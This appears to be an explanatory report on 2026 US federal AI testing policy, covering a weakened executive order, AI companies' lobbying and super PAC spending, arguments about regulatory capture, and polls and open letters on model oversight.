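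Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) cites an unnamed source who credits Sacks with the shorter window, with keeping the framework voluntary when some people wanted it mandatory, and with limiting the order to advanced models. It also reports that he and an economic adviser, Ryan Baasch, pushed for the clause against licensing. Only the shorter window was missing from the leaked draft, so the cancellation didn't produce the other three, though Sacks may have won them in an earlier round of negotiation.

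The industry also failed to get several things it wanted. A tech industry source had questioned why the Treasury should have a leading role in finding and fixing vulnerabilities, but the Treasury kept that role. Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, noted that the government would still set the standard for covered models and help to choose the partners. He thought Sacks may have won the battle over timing but "lost the war". Sacks praised the signed order and said it expressly forbade a new licensing system, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026).

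The order Trump refused to sign didn't include mandatory testing, so these texts give little support to the idea that the calls of 21 May defeated it. The texts are better evidence that a few people could change the length of even a voluntary review.

### What the lobbying disclosures record

Federal law requires companies to report each quarter how much they spend on lobbying. Issue One, a group that campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics, compiled the figures for April to June 2026, the quarter in which the White House drafted and signed the order.

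| Company | Federal lobbying, April to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Anthropic and OpenAI spend much less on lobbying than the older technology giants, but their spending has grown quickly. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first quarter, both records at the time. Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. It lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

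Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, again the most of any Big Tech company (Gold 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two groups presumably count differently, so it is safer to rely on POGO's growth figure than to compare the two groups' totals.

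These sums are small compared with what companies stand to lose. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would fine a company at least $1 million a day for not complying, so Meta's quarterly lobbying budget would cover about six days of fines. Lobbying could therefore seem worth the money even to a company that doubted it would have much effect.

However, companies report one total for all their lobbying, and Meta also has a lot at stake in laws on privacy, children and competition. Companies list the subjects and bills they lobbied on but don't have to say which side they took, so Anthropic and an opponent of testing could file nearly identical forms.

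Phone calls are a bigger gap in the disclosures, because the law covers only people who lobby for pay and spend a substantial part of their time on it. A chief executive who calls the president, or an informal adviser with investments in the industry, would usually not have to register. The most effective lobbying reported in 2026 may therefore have cost nothing and be missing from the disclosures.

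### Campaign money on both sides

AI companies and their executives also spend on elections, mostly through super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with their campaigns. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterms, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

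Most of the money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of federal rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has received significant backing from Anthropic.

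*Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given $40 million, in two equal donations, to Public First Action, the nonprofit that leads the Public First network. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic has stipulated that its money can't be spent on elections, and that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network. Donations restricted in this way can still free up other donors' money for campaigning.

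Like its rival, Public First is not funded mainly by small donors. Public First (2026) told the Federal Election Commission that it received $3,410,150 in contributions from April to June, of which only $250 came in donations too small to itemise.

Fortune (2026) reported in June that groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the year's elections, against $22 million for groups favouring faster innovation. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that advocates secure AI, was therefore wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Leading the Future, a pro-AI super PAC, had much more in reserve. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that it still had $31.5 million at the end of June, after passing $20 million to two affiliates.

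The two networks spent the most on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act. Sledge counts $21.3 million spent for or against him, about 42% of the networks' $50.7 million total for all primaries. Stan reports slightly more, with over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

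That race wasn't a clear victory for either side. The better-funded side lost, so money alone didn't decide it. Leading the Future spent over $8 million to defeat a supporter of AI safety, but the winner also supports AI safety and doesn't oppose regulation.

The general election is even harder to interpret. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats, and a committee that backs likely winners will have a high win rate whether or not it persuades anyone. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. But most Republicans that either network backed in close races lost, which suggests that the national swing to the Democrats mattered more than AI did.

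### What spending can and cannot prove

The records are good evidence that companies and investors care about federal AI policy and disagree about it, but they can't establish that a donation changed an official's decision. Donors often give to politicians who already agree with them, so a link between donations and votes wouldn't prove that the money changed the votes. For testing mandates, there are no votes to compare with donations, because single senators stopped Warner's and Kennedy's bills in September without a recorded vote.

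Political spending may influence legislators even when the candidates it supports lose. Sledge describes how the AI networks copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that used a huge reserve to punish its opponents in 2024. A legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a testing bill, and no record would show that effect.

Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, notes that Leading the Future's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. Public First Action doesn't have to either, although Anthropic has disclosed its own contributions to the group.

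Companies can buy access to the president more directly. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* reports that technology and AI corporations gave $6 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump, and $50.1 million to Leading the Future. Nobody has tied the $6 million to any decision about model testing.

### Two kinds of regulatory capture

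In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. A few companies with a lot at stake will organise and pay lobbyists, while millions of people who each lose a little will not. Stigler thought an industry would ask the state for subsidies, help in fixing prices, curbs on substitutes for its products, and barriers to new competitors. For example, he tried to explain the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s partly by the interests of the railways that competed with trucking.

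Stigler worried mostly about rules that protect established companies, but people who study AI policy tend to worry more about rules that are too weak. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who were mainly concerned that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation with the wrong priorities. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and companies' control of information in 9. These are experts' opinions from before the events of 2026, not measurements of influence.

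There is fairly good, though limited, evidence that industry pressure weakened the rules. The maximum review period fell by two-thirds after companies complained, and Trump reportedly waited for their agreement before signing. Control of information has also mattered. OpenAI limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and the White House shared details of its August framework only with participating companies.

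Other facts suggest that AI companies had not wholly captured the government. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's best models. Officials also pressed Meta to submit its models for testing.

The companies also want different things, and OpenAI's own position seems inconsistent. It supported the order while its president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future, a network that wants lighter regulation. According to Semafor, OpenAI was also pushing for state rules, with the White House's approval, although Leading the Future wants federal law to override such rules. Brockman may disagree with his colleagues, or the company may prefer state rules it has helped shape.

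### Is Amodei's plan regulatory capture?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called Amodei's November plan for mandatory testing "regulatory capture". Earle reports that some members of Congress have similar suspicions about Anthropic. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, explained the reasoning to Earle: "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

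This suspicion is reasonable because compliance has fixed costs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inspections and paperwork cost every covered developer $20 million a year. That is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.2% for one that earns $10 billion. A rule can therefore favour the largest companies even if it applies to everyone equally.

Giving the government power to block risky models could hurt open-weight developers most. They can't withdraw a model after release, so the government would probably block theirs more often. Their free models also put pressure on Anthropic's prices, and hindering them would resemble the curbs on substitutes that Stigler said industries seek from government.

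But the proposals don't look much like an attempt to keep out new companies. The version Anthropic put to Congress in June exempts smaller developers, so a start-up could reach a considerable size before the rules applied. The November plan's waiting period for much stronger models would also bind whichever company is ahead, which is often Anthropic. If competitors used that time to catch up, the rule would weaken Anthropic's position.

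A common pause could still suit all the leading companies, since each could sell its current models for longer without fear of being overtaken. Amodei opposes a general pause, which is some evidence against this.

Sacks also has an interest in the outcome. He founded the investment firm Craft Ventures (PYMNTS, *Trump Puts Planned AI Order on Hold*, 2026), and technology investors may gain from lighter rules. But arguing about motives does little to settle the question when nearly everyone who understands the technology stands to gain or lose from its regulation. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists favoured laws closing bars on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers favoured them because they removed competition. The bootleggers' support was not evidence of whether Sunday closing was a good idea.

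Looking at the details of a bill is more useful. Congress could have government scientists with no stake in any developer write the tests. It could fund the testing with fees that rise with a developer's revenue, which would largely remove the advantage of size. If Anthropic opposed changes like these, Sacks's charge would be much more convincing.

### Who wrote the September accord?

Critics have also charged that the companies drafted the accord that six of them signed in September. The charge is plausible because, under the accord, each company judges its controls against its own intentions and hires its own auditor.

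But a White House that dislikes regulation could have written the same terms without any help. Basu describes the pact as deliberately light-touch and names who signed it, but not who wrote it. No public draft or named participant has settled who did. The evidence may stay hidden for years, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the president's closest staff. Emails between the companies and an agency such as the Commerce Department would be easier to get.

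Companies normally help write voluntary commitments, since they wouldn't sign them otherwise. Their involvement would be more troubling if Congress copied the text into law, as the accord suggests it might. Legislators would then start from terms the regulated companies had already accepted, and would have to argue for every addition.

### What the polls ask

The Future of Life Institute released a poll of Republican voters on 22 May, the day after the Republican president refused to sign a voluntary order. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that pose a national security threat.

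The institute campaigns for such rules, and Kahn's article gives neither the sample size nor the exact questions. The missing sample size probably doesn't matter much, because with 1,000 respondents the margin of error on a figure of 79% would be about 2.5 percentage points, which is far too small to change the majority.

The wording of the questions could have strongly affected the answers. At least 8% of respondents must have favoured the power to block a dangerous model without favouring tests before release, although it is hard to see how officials would identify such a model without testing it. The second question, as Kahn describes it, assumes the model is a threat, and few people want the government to do nothing about a threat. A question that mentioned delays, costs or competition with China would probably get less support.

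In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI then developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. *Reward, Risk, and Regulation* (2025) reports that 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed. The rules had the support of 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans. Gallup worked on the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. The think tank is concerned largely with competition against China, so it had no obvious reason to want this answer.

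Gallup's question is better evidence of what people would give up for safety, but Gallup didn't ask about compulsory testing. Someone who chose "rules" could be satisfied with a law that only required companies to publish their safety plans. The survey also came a year before Mythos Preview, when few people had reason to think about models that hack.

### Two open letters

Some of Trump's most loyal supporters wanted more oversight of AI than he was willing to sign. In the week of the cancelled signing, more than 60 of his supporters, including Steve Bannon, sent him an open letter about AI organised by Humans First, a conservative group. Accounts differ on how much more they asked for. Frazier and Rozenshtein say they asked for mandatory testing. Gizmodo reports that they urged Trump to sign the order and wanted more oversight. Kahn writes that they wanted the government to test and approve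 powerful models before release, which would be licensing.

The letter is good evidence of a split among Trump's supporters, but 60 activists can't speak for Republican voters. It mattered politically because it made support for regulation respectable on the right, so a Republican senator who backs a testing bill can now point to Bannon as well as to Democrats.

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July, twelve days after Hugging Face announced that it had been broken into. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories know more about the technology than almost anyone else, and many of them presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so the letter is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

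However, the letter is about how fast AI helps to build better AI, not whether the NSA should test a model for hacking ability. Someone could sign it and still think voluntary testing was working well. The signers were also self-selected, so we can't tell from the letter what share of AI researchers agree with them.

### How much do voters care?

Politicians may not adopt stricter rules even if large majorities want them. According to Stigler's theory, one reason is that a strong preference held by a few companies can defeat a weak one held by millions of people. Voters who choose a candidate for her position on AI testing have to give up other things they want, which survey respondents do not.

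In July Axios judged that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone. The November results suggest that voters do care about AI data centres. They rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day, Stan reports, and Graham's opponent in South Carolina had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Data centres are large, noisy and close to people's homes, and many voters blame them for higher electricity bills, but classified hacking tests do not affect voters in these ways.

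Opponents of the industry may read too much into its unpopularity. A candidate can win votes by opposing a data centre without taking any position on whether the NSA should test a model before its release. The same voters could become much more interested in testing after a cyberattack that closed their hospital.
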